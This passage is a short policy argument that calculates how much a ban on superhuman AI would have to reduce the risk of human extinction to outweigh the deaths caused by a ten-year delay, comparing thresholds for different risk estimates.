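A rough calculation shows how much a ban would have to lower the chance of human extinction to justify the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ban that postpones it by ten years would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. About eight billion people are alive now, so counting only them, the ban is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superhuman AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 3.75 points.

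Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should accept ten years of lost cures if the ban removes most of that risk, but somebody who puts it at 0.5% should not, however well the ban works. Bounded systems make the ban more worthwhile for both, because every disease that human-level AI helps to cure in the meantime reduces the harm from delay. A weakly enforced ban that removes only a twentieth of a 10% risk lowers it by half a percentage point, which is too little to justify ten years of lost cures.
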